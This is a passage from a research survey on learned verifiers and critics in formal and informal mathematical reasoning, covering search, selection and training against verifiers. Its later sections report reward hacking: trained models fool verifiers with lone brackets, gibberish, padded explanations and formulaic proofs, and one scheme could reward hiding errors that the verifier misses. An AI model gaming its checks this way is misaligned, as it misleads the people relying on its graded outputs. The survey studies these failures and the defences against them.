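The computation needed to run a critic is a serious obstacle for learned clause selection, but it matters much less when a large language model writes the steps. The critic accounts for less than 0.1% of the running time in *Compile to Compress* and 0.89% of spending in LEVER, so saving even 1% of the total would make up for running it. Training is a separate expense, and it is easier to justify for a system that will work on many problems.

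Since running a critic takes so little compute, its value depends mainly on how much better choices could help. On miniF2F, the 32-billion-parameter prover in *Compile to Compress* solved 206 problems with random choices and 212 with the critic. Of the 180 problems that the original prover could solve within four attempts, random choices missed only one. Most of the gain came from harder problems, including the 38 that the original prover failed to solve in 64 attempts, where the critic raised the number solved from 7 to 10. These numbers are small, but they fit the expectation that a critic matters little when almost any order of search would succeed.

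### Why ranking goals is different from accepting proofs

These experiments counted the theorems for which Lean accepted a proof. None measured how often a critic would accept a false proof, because the kernel had already rejected any the critic favored. A critic could rate many false goals highly and still increase the share of theorems solved, provided it rated useful goals higher on average.

The closest evidence comes from VERITAS, where the critic predicted whether the search would succeed on each theorem that was still open. The system later solved 25 of the 31 theorems with a predicted chance of at least 60%, and 3 of the 52 with a chance below 10%. These predictions are accurate enough to guide how a budget is divided, although the theorems below 10% received a smaller budget, which lowered their success rate. But accepting every theorem with a prediction of at least 60% would have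 meant accepting six without a proof. The critic also marked 21 theorems as false as stated, and the system proved one of them.

The critic estimated whether a search would succeed, not whether a finished proof was correct, so even these figures are not error rates for judging proofs. A statement left unproved may still be true. A high value for an open goal means that the search can probably find a proof. An outcome value model makes the same kind of prediction about a partial solution in ordinary language.

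Most of these critics also depend on Lean while they work. In HyperTree Proof Search and *LeanProgress*, the critic receives only goals produced by legal steps, so it is not trained to recognise an illegal one. The critic in *Compile to Compress* does receive faulty proofs, but with Lean's error messages inserted at the lines where the errors occur. Without Lean, it would not have these messages to show where a proof fails.

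A bias that helps a search could also make a score useless for deciding whether to accept a proof. When LEVER searches for short proofs, it multiplies the critic's length estimates by 0.2, because low estimates make it keep looking for shorter proofs. This is safe only because the kernel checks the final proof.

A model that both proposes and judges steps may also overrate the steps it tends to propose. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover in which one model does both with almost the same prompt, which is convenient for search but carries this risk. In the small proof tree above, the critic scored the step that relied on n + k ≤ m, which is false in general, above the valid induction. The search exposed the error because Lean required a proof of that goal. A system that accepted arguments based on the critic's score would have accepted the invalid one.

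## Experiments in which a learned verifier steers or selects informal reasoning

A system that reasons in ordinary language cannot use a proof checker such as Lean to reject an illegal step or check a finished proof. It can still use a learned verifier to choose among many solutions, or to decide which partial solutions to continue. Both methods can help when the system makes only a few attempts. With many attempts the evidence is mixed, because the extra attempts can bring no improvement when the verifier is weak, while results keep improving with some stronger verifiers.

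### Best-of-n selection and beam search

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of n complete solutions. Researchers compare it with majority voting and repeated sampling, neither of which needs a verifier. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. Repeated sampling keeps all n solutions and counts a problem as solved if any of them is correct. The share of problems it solves is its coverage.

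Step-level beam search uses the verifier before any solution is finished:

1. The model writes K candidates for the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best b and deletes the rest.
3. The model writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which makes K candidates again.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has b complete solutions.

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number x for which x² = 3x. The answer is 0. With K = 4 and b = 2, the first round might look like this (the scores are illustrative).

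| Candidate first step | Sound? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both sides by x, so x = 3 | no | 0.90 | kept |
| Cancel one x on each side, so x = 3 | no | 0.88 | kept |
| Subtract 3x, so x(x − 3) = 0 | yes | 0.80 | deleted |
| Try x = 1, which does not work | yes | 0.40 | deleted |

Dividing by x is invalid because x may be 0, which is the solution the problem asks for. Both survivors contain this error, so unless a later step corrects it, every finished solution will give 3. Best-of-4 selection would have let the model finish all four, and the verifier might have judged the complete solutions more accurately.

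### Where step labels come from

A verifier may overrate the division by x because of the labels in its training data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is valid but a poor suggestion. The labelers mostly saw solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite their wrong answers, because each had to contain an error the verifier had missed.

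*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step using eight of the sampled continuations described earlier instead of human annotators. The soft label is the fraction of these continuations that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

The next table shows how these labels can be wrong. In the second row, one of the eight continuations corrects the mistake.

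| Step | Question asks for | Continuations with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label | Human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by x, so x = 3 | largest solution | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | negative |
| Divide by x, so x = 3 | smallest solution | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | negative |
| Subtract 3x, so x(x − 3) = 0 | smallest solution | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | positive |

When the question asks for the largest solution, the false step gets a perfect label, higher than the soft label of the sound step in the last row. All three steps count as correct under the hard label. A sound step can also get a label of 0 if the problem is too difficult for the model that writes the continuations.

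*Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one with the potential to reach the right answer, and Wang and colleagues accept some noise in exchange for labels that are easy to produce. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses the hard label to find the first error by binary search. If a continuation from the midpoint reaches the right answer, the search treats the first half as sound and moves to the second. A continuation that recovers from an early mistake therefore sends the search to the wrong half.

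In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on labels from three sources. They scored each verifier on how often it picked a right answer from eight solutions and how well it found the first wrong step. The second score runs from 0 to 100 and combines performance on flawed and sound solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answer picked from 8 | Finding the first error |
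|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgments | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human marks | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The three verifiers differ little in picking answers, where majority voting beat them all with 66.2%, but they differ greatly in finding errors. A verifier can evidently pick answers about as well as others while missing many more invalid steps.

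Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which the continuations and a language model placed the error at the same point, about 40% of the data. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones on the filtered data, possibly because soft labels below 1 make sound steps harder to distinguish from false ones. The final 7-billion-parameter verifier picked a right answer 67.6% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter verifier did so 69.3% of the time.

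### Selection from hundreds of solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gave the first warning that choosing from more candidate solutions can hurt. It introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. When the verifier selected the best of 100 solutions, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a model with 175 billion that answered once.

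Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of a larger sample. This is the same mechanism as in the earlier theoretical example, where the top score eventually went to rare but badly overrated answers.

The remedy was a majority vote among the solutions the verifier ranked highest. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. It probably helps because when the verifier overrates a wrong solution for some unusual reason, few other solutions usually reach the same answer.

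Lightman and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Their process reward model's lead over majority voting and an outcome verifier grew with the number of solutions, and the solution it ranked highest was correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The verifier was a version of GPT-4, and its training data concentrated on wrong solutions that earlier versions of the verifier had overrated. Such solutions make best-of-n selection fail, so the choice of data may explain part of the difference from the 2021 result. It is unclear how much, because the model, the problems and the kind of label also changed.

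### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B and built two verifiers from each: an outcome value model trained on the final answers of 50 to 100 solutions per training problem, and a process reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels.

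The experiment compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling at equal numbers of complete solutions, from 1 to 32. Beam search generated eight candidates for the next step of each path it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling.

With one solution, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the outcome value model had lost its lead at 4 solutions. At 32 solutions, it trailed repeated sampling by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH, and search with the process reward model trailed by nearly 30 points on MATH.

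MATH grades its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). In two further tests, Yu and colleagues left one level out of the training data, level 4 in one test and level 5 in the other, to see how the search handled unfamiliar problems. The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B.

| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
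|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, guided search mostly does worse on harder problems, which are where people most want to use it. Unfamiliar problems increase the deficit by 6 to 9 points with the outcome value model but by only 1 to 2 with the process reward model. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data contributed to the process reward model's poor results.

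Writing more candidates per step did not help either. With eight surviving paths, additional candidates left coverage unchanged or lowered it.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches in which the outcome value model kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of several sampled continuations reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator failed to write a valid one. Some partial solutions counted as valid may contain a false step, because the test checks only whether a continuation reaches the right answer.

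These losses were most common where valid candidates were scarce. This fits the acceptance formula, since a fixed error rate does more damage when few candidates are valid.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 solutions is correct, even when nothing identifies which one. That is the right measure if an exact checker examines every solution, as Lean can for formal proofs. A system that reasons informally has to pick one, and it loses some of the advantage of repeated sampling whenever it picks badly. The experiment shows that these verifiers are poor filters, but not that 32 unfiltered solutions are better for someone who needs a single answer.

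### Discarded paths and postponed clauses

Beam search deletes the sound step x(x − 3) = 0, much as some provers discard clauses above a weight limit. A first-order prover with an age queue would only postpone the step.

Keeping every path does not make up for poor scores, however. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared search methods on 23 sets of problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter verifier from Zhang and colleagues. Their best-first search keeps all partial solutions, always continues the highest-scoring one, and stops at the first complete solution. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they measured whether the answer the search returned was correct.

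| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 paths kept | 71.8% to 71.9% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| Best-first search, adjusted for depth | 48.1% |
| At least one of 8 correct (coverage) | 79.8% |

Beam search generated considerably more text than best-of-8 selection but did not beat it, which supports the doubts about guided search. The difference in their results is too small to show that beam search is worse.

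Best-first search probably did so badly because scores for short and long partial solutions are hard to compare. A short partial solution has had little chance to go wrong, so a search that always follows the highest score can keep returning to short ones. Best-first search reached fewer complete solutions than the other methods. A prover that uses a learned score without an age queue can get stuck in a similar way.

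Monte Carlo tree search also keeps the paths it has explored, but it returns to steps it has rarely tried and relies only on the scores of complete solutions. Its much better result suggests that at least one of these differences matters. Unlike a prover, both methods can stop at a wrong solution.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. One draws the survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores, and a higher temperature setting makes the scores count less. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to survive than one with a score of 0. At that setting, the random draw still kept at least one valid path more often than strict ranking did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on the unfamiliar problems. Strict ranking may do worse because it tends to keep near-copies that share an error, as in the example with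 x² = 3x.

Like a prover that interleaves two queues, the random draw gives some places to candidates with poor scores. But it does not guarantee each candidate a turn, as an age queue does, and it deletes the candidates it does not select. The gains are also for single rounds of selection, so they do not show how much the coverage of a complete search would improve.

The other remedy has the model finish each candidate once and gives weight to the verifier's score for the complete solution, which is closer to waiting for better evidence than to interleaving. It worked best when the system ignored the score of the partial solution, with gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points.

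*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses why a search is so sensitive to errors in the score. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a viable path, but it also contains more bad paths that might score highly by chance. The risk of losing every viable path accumulates over the steps. If each step has a 5% chance of deleting them all, the probability that the search still has a viable path is 60% after ten steps and 36% after twenty.

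*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search fails even with a value function that has no estimation error, unless the number of paths it keeps grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

Joo and Klabjan's method keeps candidates that have high scores but differ from one another. For two survivors with similarity k, it maximises

total score − B × √(2 + 2k),

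where B reflects how unreliable the scores seem to be. Suppose B is 0.3, the two versions of the division by x have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the sound step x(x − 3) = 0. Keeping both false steps gives 1.78 − 0.59 = 1.19. Keeping the first false step and the sound one gives 1.70 − 0.44 = 1.26, so the sound step survives.

They tested the method with two small language models and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The method was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons. The reported average improvement over ordinary beam search is 17% to 35%, but much of this comes from two 30-problem competition sets, where one or two more correct answers make a large relative difference. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Ordinary beam search again did not consistently beat best-of-n selection.

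### Stronger verifiers and complete solutions

The best evidence that selection can keep improving comes from a model that judged its own solutions in words. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and judge each solution up to 50 times. The system compared close contenders in pairs before returning the solution with the highest average verdict.

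| Questions | One attempt | Most common answer of 200 | Best verdict of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution had an average verdict of 98%, compared with 36% for the answer 1 and 76% for the best-rated wrong answer. Majority voting could not have found the correct answer, and raising the number of votes to 1,000 barely improved results on any of the four sets.

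A larger sample helps trivially if it adds a right answer where there was none. Zhao and colleagues therefore also looked at only the questions that majority voting got wrong even though the sample already contained a right answer. Accuracy still rose with the number of solutions. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution that is also well argued, and that such solutions are easier to verify. This effect works against the one that Cobbe and colleagues reported, and which is stronger depends on whether most of the highest-scoring answers are right or wrong.

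The results in the table come from a single run, and collecting 50 verdicts on each of 200 solutions takes 10,000 judgments per question. The results are also hard to interpret. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of reasoning about video, points out that a verifier's reported gains mix its skill at choosing with its skill at the task itself. A judge that can solve a problem may recognise the right answer by solving the problem again, and may be much less useful on problems it cannot solve.

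*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports an even clearer gain on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where the model's 32 attempts included both right and wrong ones, majority voting chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and the learned verifier 3.1%. But a short program can check a Countdown solution exactly, so this result may not carry over to long arguments.

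These successes are consistent with the failures of beam search. Best-of-n selection discards nothing until the solutions are complete, so a verifier can lose the right answer only at the final choice. The verifier also scores solutions when the most information is available. Cinquin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between score and correctness near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Better verifiers might make guided search work too, and Yu and colleagues note that they did not test larger verifiers or more training data.

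### Choosing among proofs

Most of these experiments count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with right answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty reasoning, with a larger share on harder problems. The success rates therefore overstate how often the selected reasoning is sound.

Proofs usually have no final answer to vote on, so selection depends entirely on the verifier. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) studied generative verifiers that grade proofs one at a time or compare them in a tournament. Comparing every pair is more accurate than a knockout tournament, but with 16 proofs it takes 120 comparisons instead of 15. Combining grades with a tournament worked best. Averaging different judges' grades generally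 did no better than using the best single judge.

One of the test sets has 29 competition problems, each with 16 proofs written by OpenAI's o3. Only 14 of the problems have at least one correct proof. A perfect ranking would put a correct proof first for those 14, but it would still put a wrong proof first for the other 15. To avoid returning a wrong proof, the system needs a verifier that can reject all 16 proofs for a problem.

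## Experiments in which a model is trained against a learned verifier

Training against a learned verifier makes a model write more of the solutions that the verifier accepts, including wrong ones, whereas selection only chooses among solutions the model already writes. In several experiments, this training ruined models whose verifiers had looked accurate beforehand. But developers have also used learned verifiers, with elaborate defences against false acceptance, to train models that write competition proofs at gold-medal level.

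### Why training presses harder than selection

Suppose a model answers one question in 10,000 with only an opening bracket, and the verifier always accepts the bracket. If a system samples 100 answers to each question and picks the best, a bracket will appear among them on about 1% of questions. Now suppose the verifier supplies the reward in training, and each update multiplies the odds of a bracket by 1.1. After 97 updates the odds have grown about 10,000-fold, and the model gives this answer half the time. These numbers are illustrative, but a model in one of the experiments below did learn to answer with a bracket.

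A model has to find a loophole before training can reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in training, argues that a model can exploit a systematic false acceptance only if it can produce the outputs that trigger it. In one experiment the review describes, two of eight models learned to hack by themselves, and their true performance stalled. Researchers also prepared six models by first training them on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

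A model can train against a flawed verifier without exploiting its flaws more over time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a model learned to write code using test suites that consistently passed certain wrong programs. The amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the model still improved.

The training loops for ENIGMA and Deepire also trained each new model on results from a theorem prover guided by the previous one. However, exact inference rules, not the learned score, determined which runs had produced a proof, so errors in the score could not put false proofs into the training data.

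### Short answers and a stronger reference grader

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied verifiers that compare a model's final answer with a known one. About 99% of the answers accepted by hand-written rules were correct, but the rules also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, such as 45° where the key gave π/4. These false rejections were more common with stronger models, which can solve harder questions whose answers are more difficult to match by rule.

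A language model can recognise many of these equivalent answers, so Huang and colleagues had a small one check only the answers that the rules had rejected. They tried both the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a copy fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. In a test on rejected answers, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% without fine-tuning. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

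They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier and used GPT-4o as a reference grader. At each checkpoint, they had the model answer 1,000 training questions and compared the verifier's average reward with the average GPT-4o would have given. GPT-4o had agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 other answers. Its grades were not used in the reward, so training put no pressure on the model to exploit its mistakes.

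With the fine-tuned verifier, the two averages stayed close for about 450 iterations. The training reward then rose sharply, and towards the end of the run the reference reward fell steeply. The model had learned to pass by answering with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. With the untrained verifier, the two averages stayed together throughout.

The first two columns of the table give the models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on two different question sets. The third gives their accuracy on difficult science questions after training on a general science set.

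| Source of the reward | Mathematics, DeepScaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules and the untrained verifier | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rules and the fine-tuned verifier | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rules and general-verifier, fine-tuned by another team | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The mathematics results come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out the worst of the collapse. On the science questions, the model trained with the fine-tuned verifier ended up slightly worse than before training.

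To find out why this verifier failed, Huang and colleagues tested several verifiers on wrong answers designed to fool them. Fine-tuning had made the small verifier more vulnerable to some tricks. Opening phrases asserting that the answer was correct fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22%, and nearly empty answers, such as a lone symbol, fooled it 30% of the time, up from 24%. But gibberish fooled it only 11% of the time, down from 21%.

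The untrained verifier was therefore also easy to fool. Huang and colleagues suspect that it was not exploited during training because the model being trained was too weak to discover how, so a stronger model might have succeeded. Fine-tuning cannot fully explain the difference, since general-verifier was also fine-tuned and fell for many of the same tricks, yet training with it still produced better models than training with the rules alone. The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test does not show whether a model trained against it will learn to fool it.

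The safest learned verifier in these tests was xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first. The tricks almost never worked on it, and in training its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Tricks may be more likely to affect the verdict when a verifier writes out its reasoning. But omitting that reasoning may not work for proofs, because finding an error in a long proof may take much more reasoning than comparing two short answers.

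### Two experiments with an exact reference

GPT-4o can also be wrong. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by using tasks where a program can compute the true reward for every output. Neither task involves proofs in ordinary language, so the experiments are evidence about how training exploits a verifier, but they don't measure how often this happens with proofs.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and a good explanation cites the features that determine the decision. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features those are.

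The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation cites). One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features matter and an explanation cites those three and five others. The faulty verifier gives full marks, because the three are included. Precision is only 3/8, so the true score is

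2 × (3/8) × 1 / (3/8 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. They then trained the same model, which started with a true score of 0.731, against each verifier. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
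| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language model as judge | 9% | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 4% | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 13% | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 |

When trained against the last verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the verifier's average score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, yet training against it did less damage. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

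The direction of a verifier's errors therefore matters as well as their number. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the loss in true score with the formula

loss ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse explanation and u is the share of training steps that gave any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. An overrating verifier can reward a bad habit that the model is able to learn, while an underrating one mostly wastes good examples.

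The constants changed to 0.57 and 0.18 in a replication with different software and hardware. The padding verifier lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the first experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The ordering of the two kinds of error was the same in the replication, but the size of the harm remains hard to predict.

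Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, asked how much it helps to correct a verifier while training continues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write short Python programs and compared four sources of reward:

- The sound reward came from running each program on real tests.
- The frozen verifier was a simple statistical model that predicted test results from features of the code. Reddy and Karmakar fitted it once, on 1,600 tested programs.
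- The corrected verifier started out identical, but they refitted it every 25 steps using real test results for 10% of the latest programs.
- The judge-updated verifier followed the same schedule, with a language model's opinions in place of test results.

The final figures below are averages over the last 25 of 400 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Reward given | True reward | Highest true reward during training |
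|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |
| Corrected with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Updated by a language model | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Frozen | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |

The model trained against the frozen verifier received the highest reward but wrote the worst programs, which had shrunk to about 17 tokens (short pieces of text). Correcting the verifier preserved 86% of the true reward achieved with the sound source, while testing only a tenth as many programs. The language model's labels helped much less, and differed from the test results by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

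Each row comes from a single run with a deliberately weak verifier. Even with the sound reward, performance ended well below its peak, so false rewards may not explain all of the decline in the other runs. The correlation between the verifier's error on newly tested programs and exploitation was close to zero, so the error did not warn of growing exploitation as Reddy and Karmakar had hoped.

For comparison, they measured selection on the same kind of programming problem, with a language model as the judge. When the weaker of their two judges picked from 32 programs, its choices scored 73% as high as a perfect judge's would have. Selection with that judge missed some good programs, whereas the model trained against the frozen verifier lost 90% of its peak performance. The two experiments also used different verifiers, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

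### DeepSeekMath-V2

The strongest case for learned verifiers comes from systems that write competition proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier and a proof generator in alternation:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
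2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and then give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.
3. Mathematicians graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score.
4. They continued training the verifier, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's grade.
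5. They trained the generator to write proofs that the verifier scores highly, along with an honest assessment of each proof.
6. They used difficult new proofs to retrain the verifier, and began another round.

The meta-verifier addresses a weakness in step 2. If a proof deserves a 0, a verifier can receive the full reward by giving a 0 and reporting a nonexistent error. With the meta-verifier, the average grade of the written analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier gave those grades. The accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

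In step 5, the generator's reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. The second term depends on how closely the self-assessment matches the verifier's score. The table gives this reward for a fatally flawed proof, assuming the self-assessment otherwise gets full marks.

| Verifier's verdict on the flawed proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
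| Finds the flaw (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Finds the flaw (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Misses the flaw (1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Misses the flaw (1) | 1 | 1 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for omitting it if the verifier finds the error, and a lower one if the verifier misses it. The scheme therefore encourages honesty only about errors the verifier can detect. If a generator became better than its verifier at spotting a certain kind of error, training would reward it for hiding the ones the verifier misses.

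Step 6 depends on spending more computation on hard proofs. The system generates many independent analyses of a proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times. If it confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof receives their score as its label. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the label is 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds it produced all the labels automatically, and Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

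The meta-verifier directly prevents false objections, but it can also indirectly reduce false acceptances. Suppose each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent error. With 64 independent analyses, 96% of correct proofs would draw at least one false objection, so rejecting a proof over a single objection would be useless. Once the meta-verifier removes the false objections, the system can use that rule with many analyses. An error that each analysis finds only 10% of the time would escape all 64 in about one of every 850 proofs containing such an error.

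A proof with an error that no analysis can find gets a label of 1, because the meta-verifier examines only problems that the verifier has reported. The next verifier is then trained on this false acceptance.

For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times, and rewrites the best ones until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on another.

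The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified real faults in its proofs of the others. This is good evidence that a learned verifier can support training on proofs. The results do not show how much each defence contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model against a frozen verifier. They also do not report false-acceptance rates at different stages of training.

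### MaxProof

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, trained its M2 model to write proofs that a single language model graded using a set scheme. *MaxProof*, the company's account of training its later M3 model, reports that M2's scores kept rising during training. When MiniMax later compared those scores with an independent scorer's, it found that the share of proofs with a high training score and a low independent score had grown from 2.9% to 8.0%. This is a share of all proofs, so the false-acceptance rate among wrong proofs was higher.

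The style of the proofs also changed. Their average length grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and between 70% and 80% of them came to use fixed elements such as numbered step headings and a "Verification" section. The share opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At the difficult points, the model sometimes wrote "it can be shown" and moved on. Longer proofs are more likely to mention whatever a grading scheme requires, which may explain why they scored well.

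For M3, MiniMax decided to keep false acceptances low even if the verifier then rejected more correct proofs. The new training loop works as follows:

1. M3 writes several proofs of a competition problem.
2. Simple programmed rules give zero to abnormal outputs, such as overlong proofs.
3. A language model rewrites the remaining proofs in a uniform format, so that style has less influence on the score.
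4. Three verifiers score each proof. They draw on two different models, and the checks include some with a grading scheme and some without.
5. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.
6. If all the proofs of a problem receive nearly the same reward, the system skips them, because small differences are likely to be noise.

The reward is the lowest of the three verifiers' scores, so a proof scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 receives 0.2. A flawed proof earns a high reward only if all three verifiers wrongly score it highly. A correct proof receives a low reward if even one verifier scores it too low, but under this rule that mistake is preferable to rewarding a flawed proof.

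MiniMax reused the results to train two more skills. One version of the model learned to find errors, with 70% of its reward depending on whether it named the right errors and 30% on its verdict. MiniMax trained it to match the combined judgment of the earlier verifiers, so it could also learn any mistakes they shared. Another version learned to repair flawed proofs. MiniMax then combined these skills in M3.

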